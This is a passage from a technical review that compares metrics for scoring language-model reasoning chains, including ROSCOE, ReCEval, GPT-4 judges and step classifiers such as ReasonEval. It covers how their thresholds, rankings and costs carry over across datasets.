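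However, "necessitate" is too strong for the families as a whole. Together they have 15 scores that need no gold chain at scoring time, the ones He and colleagues have in mind. Seven use only downloaded models: ROSCOE's two contradiction scores and three language coherence scores, and ReCEval's entailment and inter-step scores. The other eight use a fine-tuned model by default, but the original papers tested a substitute or an alternative for each. On chains written by language models, ROSCOE's untuned encoders often matched or outperformed the tuned one.

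He and colleagues compare ReCEval with GPT-4 and describe it as a metric that needs fine-tuning. But their only ReCEval result, a D of 0.36 for overall quality on GSM8K, comes from the entailment score, which needs no fine-tuning. In Prasad and colleagues' tables, ROSCOE's best group for overall quality on GSM8K also needs no fine-tuning. This group, LI, reaches 0.28 with the NLI model as downloaded, while the two groups that use the fine-tuned encoder reach only 0.20.

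The claim also doesn't distinguish between training a model once and retraining it for every dataset. He et al. tested their method on GSM8K, ESNLI, DROP and CosmosQA. Golovneva et al. had already scored chains from all four with an encoder trained on none of them. So ROSCOE can be applied to a new dataset without new gold chains, although its scores may be less accurate there. The criticism fits ReCEval's PVI scores better, because the standard procedure is to train their models on the dataset being evaluated.

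The term "human-annotated" can be misleading here. Both families train on existing gold chains rather than step labels, and a program wrote most of the distinct chains used for ROSCOE.

However, the downloaded models were trained on human labels. The name of ReCEval's NLI model lists its training datasets, which are large collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. SNLI, a well-known dataset of this kind, has 570,000 labelled pairs. So even the scores that He and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to rely on a great deal of annotation. These labels are for ordinary sentences and already exist, so a user with a new set of reasoning problems doesn't have to collect them. But neither team trained the NLI model further on equations or multi-step arguments, so it may handle them poorly.

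## Whether the results carry over to other datasets

ROSCOE and ReCEval test their scores on particular sets of reasoning chains. Which of these results will hold for other chains depends on what the scores are used for.

To filter out bad chains, a user needs a threshold and rejects any chain that scores below it. The threshold carries over to a new dataset if it still separates sound chains from flawed ones. To pick the best of several chains, a user needs only the ranking, which carries over if sound chains still tend to score higher than flawed ones. In both cases the user also has to choose which score to use, and that choice carries over if the score that worked best on the old data is still among the best on the new.

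A metric can still rank chains correctly on a new dataset when a threshold chosen on another dataset fails. Suppose a sound chain scores 0.97 and a flawed one 0.90 in one dataset, while a sound chain scores 0.80 and a flawed one 0.60 in another. Somers' D is 1 within each dataset, but a threshold of 0.95 separates the two chains in the first dataset and rejects both in the second. Pooling the four chains lowers D to 0.5, because the sound chain from the second dataset scores below the flawed chain from the first.

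### Thresholds

Golovneva and colleagues found this pattern in ROSCOE's own test data. For scores with a high D, they plotted the middle half of the values for sound and for perturbed chains in each dataset. The two ranges barely overlapped within a dataset but overlapped a great deal across datasets.

One example in ROSCOE is Info-Chain, a score that compares the whole chain with the whole source. When tested on chains with a repeated step, its D was 0.871 on EntailmentBank and 0.995 on EQASC, so it ranked chains well on both. A threshold based on EntailmentBank would be around 0.95, but nearly all EQASC chains score below that, including the sound ones. A user who kept this threshold for EQASC would reject almost every chain, even though Info-Chain ranks chains better there than on EntailmentBank.

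The likely cause is how the problems are written. An EntailmentBank source contains facts that the chain uses, so a sound chain repeats much of its source. An EQASC source can be as short as "Where is water likely to form beads?", and a sound chain adds facts not in the question. The chain's vector will usually be further from the source's vector than in EntailmentBank, whether or not the chain has an error.

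Golovneva and colleagues saw the same drift in the strongest of the older metrics they tested, so the problem is not specific to ROSCOE. They conclude that no fixed threshold currently works across datasets. Adding a constant to the scores would not fix this, because both their average and their spread change. A user can score a sample of the new chains, check by hand which are sound, and set a threshold from the results. This requires human labels even when the metric needs no fine-tuning. Rejecting a fixed share of chains, such as the lowest-scoring tenth, avoids the labels but assumes that about a tenth of the chains are flawed.

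Thresholds carry over somewhat better for the repetition scores. An exact copy of a step brings the score to about 0 in any dataset, so a threshold just above 0 always catches copied steps, but the number of false alarms varies. No sound chain scored that low on EQASC, whose facts have little in common, but some sound chains did in every other dataset with multi-step chains, because the steps in those chains resemble each other.

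ReCEval's information gain has a similar problem, because the gains of the steps add up to a total that is limited by how probable the answer was before the first step. If the answer to a yes/no question starts with a probability of 0.5, the total can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so the lowest gain in a five-step chain can't exceed 0.14. If the answer is a sentence with an initial probability of 0.001, the lowest gain in a five-step chain can be as high as 1.38. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore reject every five-step chain for the yes/no question, however good. A threshold of 0 means the same thing on every dataset, that no step makes the answer less probable, but more than a quarter of EntailmentBank's gold chains fail it, and the share could be quite different on other datasets.

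### Choosing a score

The chains that experts labelled for *ROSCOE* let us check whether the best score on one dataset is also good on another. For each of three datasets, the table shows the reference-free score with the highest D for overall quality, and that score's D on the other two. All the scores use the tuned encoder.

| Score | DROP | GSM8K | ESNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (best on DROP) | 0.220 | −0.134 | 0.063 |
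| Self-Consistency (best on GSM8K) | 0.032 | 0.283 | −0.028 |
| Faithfulness-Token (best on ESNLI) | 0.177 | −0.012 | 0.279 |

There are six ways to pick the best score on one of these datasets and apply it to another. The average D is 0.02 (AUC 0.51). Picking the best score on each dataset with hindsight gives an average D of 0.26 (AUC 0.63). So nearly all of the benefit comes from knowing which score suits the dataset, and a user with unlabelled chains does not know that.

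Some of these rankings could be due to chance. On DROP, Grammar is only just ahead of Source-Consistency, which has a D of 0.200, and another sample of chains could reverse their order. The rankings also depend on the encoder. With SimCSE in place of the tuned encoder, Repetition-Step has the highest D on GSM8K and Info-Step on ESNLI. But sampling error can't easily explain why Self-Consistency's D drops from 0.283 on GSM8K to about 0 on the other two datasets.

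The results carry over better when a score is used for an error it was designed to detect, or a closely related one.

| Score | Error | DROP | GSM8K | ESNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition-Step | Redundancy | 0.824 | 0.514 | 0.530 |
| Source-Consistency | Factuality | 0.390 | 0.172 | 0.425 |
| Self-Consistency | Coherency | 0.187 | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| Repetition-Step | Missing step | −0.016 | 0.222 | −0.433 |
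| Perplexity-Chain | Missing step | 0.117 | −0.408 | 0.447 |

In the first three rows, D is positive on all three datasets, though its size varies and some of the errors are rare. In the last two rows, where the score has no direct connection to the error, the sign of D changes from one dataset to another. On ESNLI, a chain with a missing step tends to have a lower Perplexity-Chain score than a complete one. Someone who applied this rule to GSM8K would pick the wrong chain in about 70 percent of pairs.

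Chain length may explain why Repetition-Step changes sign. The score depends on the two most similar steps in a chain, and a shorter chain has fewer pairs that could be similar, so a chain that lacks a step may score higher than a complete one. When Golovneva and colleagues deleted a step from chains in EQASC, every shortened chain outscored every intact one (D = −1.000), presumably because most chains had only two steps and no pair was left to compare.

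Missing steps are by far the most common error in the expert-labelled chains, but they are also the error for which a score's behaviour on one dataset is the least reliable guide to its behaviour on another.

### Newer solutions to mathematics problems

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, tested ROSCOE on solutions from models that appeared after it. They did so to compare it with ReasonEval, their own classifier trained on step labels. They used four sets of solutions:

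- **MR-MATH, invalid steps.** Undergraduates with a solid background in mathematics checked solutions by two specialised models, Abel and WizardMath. They found a wrong step in 83 solutions and none in 76. All 159 reach the correct final answer.
- **MR-MATH, redundant steps.** These 300 solutions come from PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems with human labels for each step. Half contain a step that is correct but makes no progress.
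- **MR-GSM8K, original questions.** This set has about 1,400 solutions by the model MetaMath-7B, with human labels for correctness.
- **MR-GSM8K, reversed questions.** This set is about the same size, but each question gives the original answer, hides one of the original numbers, and asks for that number.

They used ROSCOE's tuned encoder but only two of ROSCOE's scores. Repetition-Token represented the whole semantic alignment group, and Repetition-Step represented the semantic similarity group. The table shows the AUC for each score, where 0.5 is chance.

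| Solutions | Repetition-Token | Repetition-Step |
|---|---|---|
| MR-MATH, invalid | 0.575 | 0.496 |
| MR-MATH, redundant | 0.539 | 0.527 |
| MR-GSM8K, original | 0.544 | 0.601 |
| MR-GSM8K, reversed | 0.579 | 0.521 |

The margin of error is about 0.09 for the invalid MR-MATH steps and 0.07 for the redundant ones, so none of the four MR-MATH results is clearly different from chance. For the larger MR-GSM8K sets, the margin is roughly 0.03, unless nearly all of the solutions have the same label. Three of the four MR-GSM8K results are therefore probably better than chance, but not by much. Other methods did far better on the same solutions, so the errors were detectable.

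This is a narrow test of whether ROSCOE can detect invalid steps. A repetition score can't directly detect a wrong calculation, because the calculation need not resemble any other step. Xia and colleagues didn't test any of the scores that compare a chain with its source, or either of the two that check for contradictions.

Their choice had some basis, though, because on the GSM8K chains that experts labelled for *ROSCOE*, the two repetition scores tracked overall quality better than any other reference-free score in their groups. Each had a D of 0.20, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.60. Repetition-Step had the same AUC on MR-GSM8K's original questions, so its weak ranking ability may have carried over to a different model's solutions to the same kind of problem. Its AUC fell to 0.52 on the reversed questions, while Repetition-Token's rose from 0.54 to 0.58, so reversing the questions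 had no consistent effect.

The result for redundant steps is worse for ROSCOE, because its repetition scores had seemed best at detecting them. Repetition-Step's D for redundancy was between 0.51 and 0.82 on the expert-labelled chains from DROP, GSM8K and ESNLI, but 0.05 on the PRM800K solutions. The drop can't be due to an unfamiliar dataset, because PRM800K's problems come from MATH, one of the datasets that ROSCOE's encoder was trained on. When Golovneva and colleagues inserted a copied step into MATH chains, Repetition-Step had a D of 0.924, so the kind of error seems to matter more here than the dataset.

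The repetition scores compare steps only with each other, so they can miss a step that makes no progress, which often isn't a copy of another step. For example, Xia and colleagues note that Abel's solutions tend to begin by restating the problem, which their classifier treats as redundant. Sound solutions to competition problems can also get lower repetition scores because they contain many similar equations.

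Xia and colleagues also used one threshold, 0.025, for both scores and all four sets. Under the formulas, a score of 0.025 means a cosine similarity of 0.95, between the two most similar steps for Repetition-Step and averaged over the best-matching tokens for Repetition-Token. The threshold therefore flags only near-copies, but it would still have flagged the sound GSM8K chain about potted plants, which scored 0.001.

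They judged this threshold by macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of flagged chains that are flawed with the share of flawed chains that get flagged, and the macro version averages this with the equivalent score for sound chains. ROSCOE's macro F1 was between 0.48 and 0.55, about what random guessing would give. On the original MR-GSM8K questions, Repetition-Step had a modest ability to rank chains, with an AUC of 0.60, but this was lost at the fixed threshold, where its macro F1 was 0.496.

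The comparison leaves out ReCEval. Xia and colleagues group it with methods that parse each step into a structured form, and expect such methods to struggle with the complex logic of datasets like MATH.

### Fact-checking and human ratings

Nandi and colleagues tested both families in March 2026, partly to compare them with their own metric, MarODE, which averages three scores. The coherence score measures whether each step leads naturally to a neighbouring one, the quality score checks for repeated words and for a consistent direction, and the evidence score measures how well the steps agree with supporting texts.

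In their first test, Nandi and colleagues gave five models 8,600 factual claims, mostly political, along with evidence and the correct verdict. The models included OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and three versions of DeepSeek. Each model wrote a step-by-step justification for every claim under three different prompts, producing 25,800 chains per model. The researchers then damaged these chains by applying up to six of 14 rules. Some rules resemble ROSCOE's, such as repeating or reordering steps. Others add an unsupported conclusion, confuse what is possible with what is necessary, or insert stray hyphens. In the second test, three experts rated 150 chains from each of four reasoning datasets.

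The table gives Somers' D for both tests. The second column shows the lowest and highest results across the models, prompts and sources of claims.

| Metric | Damaged chains | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, semantic alignment | 0.10 to 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| ROSCOE, semantic similarity | 0.11 to 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
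| ROSCOE, logical inference | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| ROSCOE, language coherence | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| ReCEval | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Language-model judge | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

On the damaged chains, a D of 0.12 means that the less damaged of two chains gets the higher score about 56 percent of the time. With ReCEval, this happens at most 52 percent of the time. These results were weak for all five models. For instance, D for ROSCOE's semantic similarity group stayed between 0.124 and 0.130.

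These figures are not directly comparable with the values around 0.9 in *ROSCOE*. Golovneva and colleagues mostly compared intact chains with damaged ones, while Nandi and colleagues graded the damage in seven levels, from no errors to six. If the levels are equally common, only 6 in 21 pairs of chains from different levels include an intact chain. For the other 15, the metric must rank two damaged chains. The grade also counts every error equally, so a stray hyphen lowers it as much as an unsupported conclusion, and a metric that rightly ignores the hyphen scores worse.

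The test may also favour MarODE. Nandi and colleagues criticise ROSCOE for being closely tied to the errors it was designed to detect, but several of their own rules damage the qualities MarODE measures. Reordering the steps should affect MarODE's coherence part, and repeating them should affect its quality part, while many of ROSCOE's scores ignore step order.

### Which versions of the metrics Nandi and colleagues tested

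Nandi and colleagues used the same small general-purpose encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for every metric that needs one, so their ROSCOE results don't show how well ROSCOE's tuned encoder works on other datasets. The change of encoder may matter for the damaged chains, since tuning greatly improved some scores on errors made by rule. It probably matters less for the human ratings, because Golovneva's team found that untuned encoders often did as well as tuned ones on chains that people had judged.

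They also describe both metrics differently from the original definitions. They write that ROSCOE's two similarity groups compare adjacent steps with each other and steps with conclusions, but most of the original scores in these groups compare the chain with its source. They write that ReCEval's correctness check compares the steps with the final conclusion, but the original tests whether each step's own premises entail that step's conclusion. These may be loose summaries of a faithful implementation. If they describe the code accurately, though, the study tested neither metric as originally defined.

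They also don't say which language model they used for ReCEval's PVI scores, which by default require models fine-tuned on gold chains, so we can't tell from their results whether a PVI model trained on one dataset works on another. A direct test would be to train T5-large on EntailmentBank, use it to score GSM8K chains, and compare the results with those from a T5-large trained on GSM8K. For ROSCOE, the expert-labelled chains already provide a test of this kind, because its encoder wasn't trained on any of the five datasets they come from.

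### Agreement with the human ratings

With 150 chains per dataset, the margin of error for D is at least 0.11, so most of the ROSCOE and ReCEval results in the human test are too small to distinguish from 0. The exceptions are ROSCOE's two similarity groups on ProofWriter and ReCEval on StrategyQA. ReCEval's D of 0.26 on StrategyQA is higher than MarODE's 0.23, but the difference is well within the margin of error. ReCEval's D of about 0 on EntailmentBank is more surprising, because Prasad and colleagues used that dataset for much of ReCEval's development.

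The choice of chains could explain some of this. Nandi and colleagues describe them as "high-quality reference data" from the four benchmarks, which suggests that they are gold chains, not solutions by models. If so, few of them contain serious errors, and the experts' ratings may mostly reflect differences in clarity and style. A metric that detects errors well could then have a D near 0. In the original tests on GSM8K, which used a model's solutions, many of them wrong, D was 0.28 for ROSCOE's logical inference group and 0.36 for ReCEval. Here the figures are −0.02 and 0.05.

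The language-model judge's result is another reason for caution. The judge was Prometheus 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. Its D on ProofWriter was exactly 0, as it would be if it had given every chain the same score. GPT-4 did much better on other chains in work by He and colleagues. Prometheus 2 may have failed because the ratings are hard to predict or because it was too weak a judge. MarODE's results show that the ratings are at least partly predictable.

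As with ROSCOE, which of MarODE's scores works best depends on the dataset. The evidence part agreed best with the human ratings on EntailmentBank, the coherence part on GSM8K, and the quality part on ProofWriter and StrategyQA. But the average of the three did at least as well as the best part on all four datasets, so users don't have to know in advance which part to trust.

Averaging helped ROSCOE less. The mean of its four groups had a D of 0.21 on ProofWriter and 0.09 on StrategyQA, higher than any single group's. On EntailmentBank and GSM8K, where none of the groups clearly agreed with the experts, the mean's D was close to 0. On the damaged chains, its D was between 0.06 and 0.10, lower than that of either similarity group alone, because the mean included two groups that barely responded to the damage.

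## Prompted judges, trained step classifiers and present uses of the two metrics

The main alternatives to ROSCOE and ReCEval are prompted judges, which are large language models instructed to rate a chain, and step classifiers, which are models trained on labelled steps. Both have done better than the two older metric families in most direct comparisons, although a step classifier can need far more annotation than either family.

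### GPT-4 as a judge

SocREval, which He and colleagues proposed partly to avoid fine-tuning, is a prompt for GPT-4. It contains one worked example, then the question and the chain to rate. GPT-4 has to answer the question itself, analyse the chain in light of its own answer, and then rate the chain from 1 ("incomprehensible and wrong") to 5 ("clear and correct"). The name refers to the Socratic method of teaching through questions.

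In one GSM8K problem, Peter has $42 and pays $7 for a ticket and $7 for popcorn each time he goes to the cinema. The chain subtracts $14 for popcorn, divides the remaining $28 by 7, and gets four visits. GPT-4 rated this chain 5 when it was asked only for a rating. When it had to solve the problem first, it found the correct answer, three, and rated the chain 2, as the human expert had. Solving the problem first doesn't always help, though. On another problem, GPT-4 reached the same correct answer as the chain but still rated the chain 1, while the expert rated it 5.

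The table shows Somers' D for overall quality on the chains that experts labelled for *ROSCOE*.

| Dataset | GPT-4 with SocREval | GPT-4, rating only | ROSCOE, reference-free | ROSCOE with a gold chain | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| e-SNLI | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 | – |
| DROP | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.22 | – | – |
| CosmosQA | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.18 | – | – |
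| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 | – | – |

An average D of 0.58 means that the better of two chains gets the higher score about 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 63 percent for reference-free ROSCOE. If anything, the comparison favors ROSCOE, because its figures use the best score for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. GPT-4's five-point scale also produces many ties, which lower D. The average barely changed when He and colleagues rephrased the prompt five times, so lucky wording explains little of the result. However, GPT-4 may have seen some of these public datasets in training.

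The table has only one result for ReCEval, on GSM8K, so the comparison with it is limited to that dataset. According to He and colleagues, this is because Prasad's team tested ReCEval only on GSM8K, but the later version of the ReCEval paper also covers DROP.

On GSM8K, GPT-4's own solution seems to substitute for a gold chain. ROSCOE reaches a D of 0.81 with a gold chain, almost the same as the 0.82 SocREval reaches without one. When He and colleagues removed the instruction to solve the problem first, SocREval's D fell to 0.62. Removing the analysis instead lowered it only to 0.81.

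Some of this gain may come from checking the final answer. The experts rated GSM8K chains with wrong answers much lower than the rest, and GPT-4 tended to overrate those chains when it gave only a rating. A judge that has solved the problem can correct this by comparing its answer with the chain's, without finding the faulty step. This comparison doesn't help with chains that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

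SocREval also tracks some individual errors less well than ROSCOE's best score for each. Its average D is 0.34 for redundancy, against ROSCOE's 0.69, and about zero for grammar, against 0.44. These errors had little effect on the experts' ratings of overall quality, so a score that closely matches those ratings should depend little on these errors. For missing steps, which mattered most to the experts, SocREval does better, at 0.52 against 0.33. He et al. did not try asking GPT-4 about each error separately.

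All these figures come from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023 rating chains written by the older GPT-3, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Classifiers trained on step labels

A step classifier reads a problem and a chain and gives a verdict on every step. Such models are often called process reward models, because developers also use them to reward good steps when training other models. ReasonEval, by Xia and colleagues, sorts steps into three classes:

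- **Positive:** the step is correct and helps to solve the problem.
- **Neutral:** the step is correct but makes no progress.
- **Negative:** the step is wrong.

To build it, they took existing language models with 7 or 34 billion parameters and replaced the last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs three probabilities. They read off these probabilities at the last token of each step. Two scores follow:

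validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

A step with probabilities of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05 for positive, neutral and negative has a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.80, so it is probably correct but useless. A chain's validity is the lowest validity among its steps, and its redundancy is the highest redundancy among them. Unlike most of ROSCOE's scores, these directly identify the suspect step.

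The training data are the human step labels in PRM800K, about 800,000 of them for 75,000 solutions, which use the same three classes.

ReasonEval did far better than ROSCOE at detecting MR-MATH solutions with invalid steps, a task where checking the final answer doesn't help. The 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval had an AUC of 0.91, while ROSCOE's two repetition scores were near chance. That version had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4 using a different prompt from SocREval's. For judging individual steps, the scores were 0.78 and 0.61.

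Redundant steps remained difficult to detect. No version of ReasonEval had an AUC above 0.66 for identifying solutions that contain one, even though the test solutions came from PRM800K itself. Xia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy being ambiguous, since annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a restatement helps.

Step classifiers can also be trained without human labels. Math-Shepherd, another classifier in the comparison, learned from automatic labels for 440,000 solutions. Lee and Hockenmaier place it among models trained on "utility", meaning how likely a step is to lead to the correct answer. Such labels require the answer to each problem, but no one has to read the steps. They are noisier than human labels, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a sound one. Math-Shepherd had an AUC of 0.77 at detecting which MR-MATH solutions contain an invalid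 step. ReasonEval reached 0.85 with the same base model and about a sixth as many labelled solutions.

### Data and cost

The table compares what each method needs.

| Method | Gold chains | Step labels | Size of model | Work per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, tuned encoder | Seven existing datasets, for one round of training | None | Under 1 billion parameters | Many short comparisons |
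| ReCEval, PVI scores | By default, the training split of the dataset to be scored | None | Under 1 billion | A few short passes per step |
| ReCEval, NLI scores | None | None | Under 1 billion | Many short comparisons |
| SocREval | None, but one worked example | None | Undisclosed (GPT-4) | A long prompt and a written reply |
| ReasonEval | None | About 800,000, by humans | 7 or 34 billion | One pass over the chain |
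| Math-Shepherd | None, but correct answers | Automatic, for 440,000 solutions | 7 billion | One pass over the chain |

ReasonEval avoids gold chains but needs more human judgements than either older family. ROSCOE's encoder was trained on gold chains for about 126,000 problems, not counting chains written by a program. Labelling a step takes less time than writing a solution, so the counts are not directly comparable. Golovneva's experts needed two and a half minutes per chain, and at that rate, labelling 75,000 solutions would still take more than 3,000 hours.

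Someone who wants to score mathematics can download the finished classifier, as with ROSCOE's encoder. Other subjects are harder because, as Lee and Hockenmaier note, most data for training and testing such models cover either simple questions or narrow fields like competition mathematics. A law firm or hospital would have to collect new step labels or hope that a classifier trained on mathematics also works on its documents. A prompted judge needs no new training data, but the user should still test it on some labelled chains.

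Classifiers also need a threshold. Xia and colleagues used 0.5 for validity in their main tests. They used 0.25 to estimate how often correct answers came with flawed steps, and chose that value partly by checking solutions by hand.

The computation needed to score a chain is roughly proportional to the model's parameters times the tokens it reads. For a chain of ten steps and a source of five sentences, each 20 tokens long, ReCEval's check for contradictions needs 95 comparisons of 40 tokens, or 3,800 tokens, while a step classifier can read the whole text once, as 300 tokens. If the NLI model has 0.4 billion parameters and the classifier 7 billion, the products are 1,520 and 2,100, which is not a large difference. The small models' main advantage is that they fit on cheap hardware. Training the 7-billion-parameter versions of ReasonEval took four A100s, a type of data-centre chip, and the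 34-billion-parameter version took 16.

Having a judge write out its analysis makes each chain more expensive to score. SocREval costs up to 2.1 times as much as asking GPT-4 for a rating alone. He et al. acknowledge that it is also more expensive to run than ROSCOE or ReCEval, but argue that avoiding fine-tuning and gold chains may save more than the extra expense. Whether it does depends on how many chains there are to score, since training is a one-time cost.

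### Newer judges and classifiers

In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 25 classifiers and prompted models on 6,216 items. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert errors of eight types, such as redundant steps, contradictions and missing conditions. A ninth category contains only correct solutions and tests whether a model accepts different routes to the same answer. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved more than 92 percent of the changes.

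PRMScore combines two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50. The table shows the overall score and the averages for two groups of errors.

| Model | Type | Overall | Redundant or circular steps | Incorrect or inconsistent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Judge | 68.8 | 66.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Classifier | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 |
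| GPT-4o | Judge | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Classifier | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 |
| ReasonEval-34B | Classifier | 60.5 | 51.5 | 63.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | Classifier | 60.1 | 55.6 | 63.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | Classifier | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 |

The best classifier nearly matched the best judge overall. It was slightly better at detecting incorrect steps but much worse at detecting useless ones. In early 2025, both still performed well below humans.

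Many classifiers tended to mark wrong steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5 percent of correct steps but caught only 21.2 percent of wrong ones, while GPT-4o caught 58.2 percent. ReasonEval's training on PRM800K may have contributed to this, since that data may include some of the original solutions with their steps labeled correct.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested four newer models as judges on 600 PRMBench items: Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and o4-mini. They report different measures, so their results can't be compared with the PRMScores above. The models classified between 70 and 82 percent of steps correctly. A model that approved every step would score about 84 percent on the full benchmark, where an average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. The rate at which the models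 found the first error, 58 to 66 percent, is more informative. All four are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current ones probably do better.

Giving these models the correct answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and only a tiny one in the other. This fits the suspicion that SocREval's gains come partly from checking answers, because knowing the answer helps much less when the task is to find the wrong step. The models and tasks differ too much for this result to confirm it.

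Lee and Hockenmaier compared an NLI model of the type ROSCOE and ReCEval use with prompted judges on REVEAL, a set of labelled chains about everyday knowledge. The NLI model was good at checking whether a step agrees with the source, but more than 10 percentage points behind the judges at checking whether a step follows logically. This is a particular problem for ReCEval's entailment score, which depends on the second ability.

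### Choosing among sampled chains with ReCEval

Prasad and colleagues also used ReCEval to improve a model's answers. They sampled 20 chains for each GSM8K problem and kept the one with the best score, which raised accuracy from 17.3 to 20.5 percent. This method needs no threshold, because it only compares chains for the same problem. It assumes that a chain with a better score is more likely to have the right answer, which can fail when the argument for a wrong answer is smooth.

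The study doesn't compare ReCEval with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the samples and needs no metric. He and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting over 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 60.1 to 78.0 percent. That model was much stronger than the one in the study, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Without a test of voting on the same 20 chains, we can't tell whether ReCEval does better.

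A good step classifier can choose correct answers more often than voting does. Song and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from QwQ, a reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems. Voting was right 56.1 percent of the time on average, while each of the seven classifiers they tested was right between 72.7 and 75.1 percent of the time.

Among the seven classifiers, skill at finding wrong steps did not predict accuracy at choosing solutions. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore but the second-best accuracy, and Somers' D between the two measures was −0.05. With so few classifiers and such similar accuracies, these results can't rule out a connection, but they do make ReCEval's modest gain on GSM8K weak evidence of how well it finds faulty steps.

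### ROSCOE as a measure of human preferences

Li and colleagues studied why people prefer one model's explanation to another's. They collected 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and 80 from a smaller benchmark. They trained a model to predict people's choices from ROSCOE's scores and measured how much each score contributed.

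This assumes that each score measures the quality it is named after, and does so equally well for answers in different styles. Li and colleagues found the scores too noisy and too sensitive to style, so they used three prompted judges for their main results. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of people's choices. ROSCOE's reference-free scores are weak on correctness and completeness, so they would have been poorly suited to this question even without the noise.

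Results also varied by judge on the smaller benchmark, where conciseness counted against an answer when GPT-4o supplied the scores but not when Gemini did. Li and colleagues recommend using several judges and reporting each one's results.

### ROSCOE's categories without its formulas

*LlamaV-o1* (2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 1,000 questions about images, with 4,173 checked reasoning steps. GPT-4o scores a model's chain against the reference chain on ten qualities, and the step score is the average of the ten. The qualities have the same names as ROSCOE's ten semantic alignment scores, from Faithfulness-Step to Missing Step, but GPT-4o's ratings replace ROSCOE's cosine similarities.

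The paper argues for using a reference because reference-free metrics can give a high score to a chain that a small error has ruined. This is a fair criticism of similarity scores, but the paper describes ROSCOE as reference-free even though six of the ten ROSCOE scores it borrows require a gold chain.

Comparing chains with one reference assumes that a good chain will resemble it. The references here may also favour GPT-4o, which drafted them before human checkers corrected more than a quarter of the data. GPT-4o was also both the judge and one of the models tested. It got the highest step score, 76.7, although three other models had more correct final answers. GPT-4o may explain its reasoning better, but a bias towards its own style would produce the same pattern.

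### ROSCOE as evidence that chains have improved

Ling and colleagues use ROSCOE to evaluate CRAFT, their method for combining several chains into a better one. CRAFT samples five chains for a problem, removes steps that have little in common with the rest, and builds a graph of how the remaining steps depend on each other. A language model then writes a new chain from the graph. The new chains scored higher than ordinary ones for faithfulness, grammar, perplexity and consistency with the source, with both models and on all four datasets.

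This use assumes that a higher score means better reasoning, but CRAFT's chains are also much shorter. With GPT-5.4-nano on Omni-MATH, the average length fell from 40.4 steps to 7.2. Source-Consistency is less prone to false alarms in short chains. The grammar score in this test is the worst step's score, which tends to be higher when there are fewer steps. Shortening the chains could therefore raise at least two of the four scores even if the reasoning were no better. Comparing chains of similar length would help separate the effect of length from that of better reasoning.

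CRAFT also had the most accurate answers in seven of eight tests. This is the stronger evidence for it, although correct answers don't prove that the steps are sound.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Ling and colleagues gave four models the correct answers to CosmosQA questions, and ROSCOE's scores for the models' chains improved significantly. ROSCOE compared the chains with a text that contained the correct option, so a model could raise its score just by repeating the answer it had been given.
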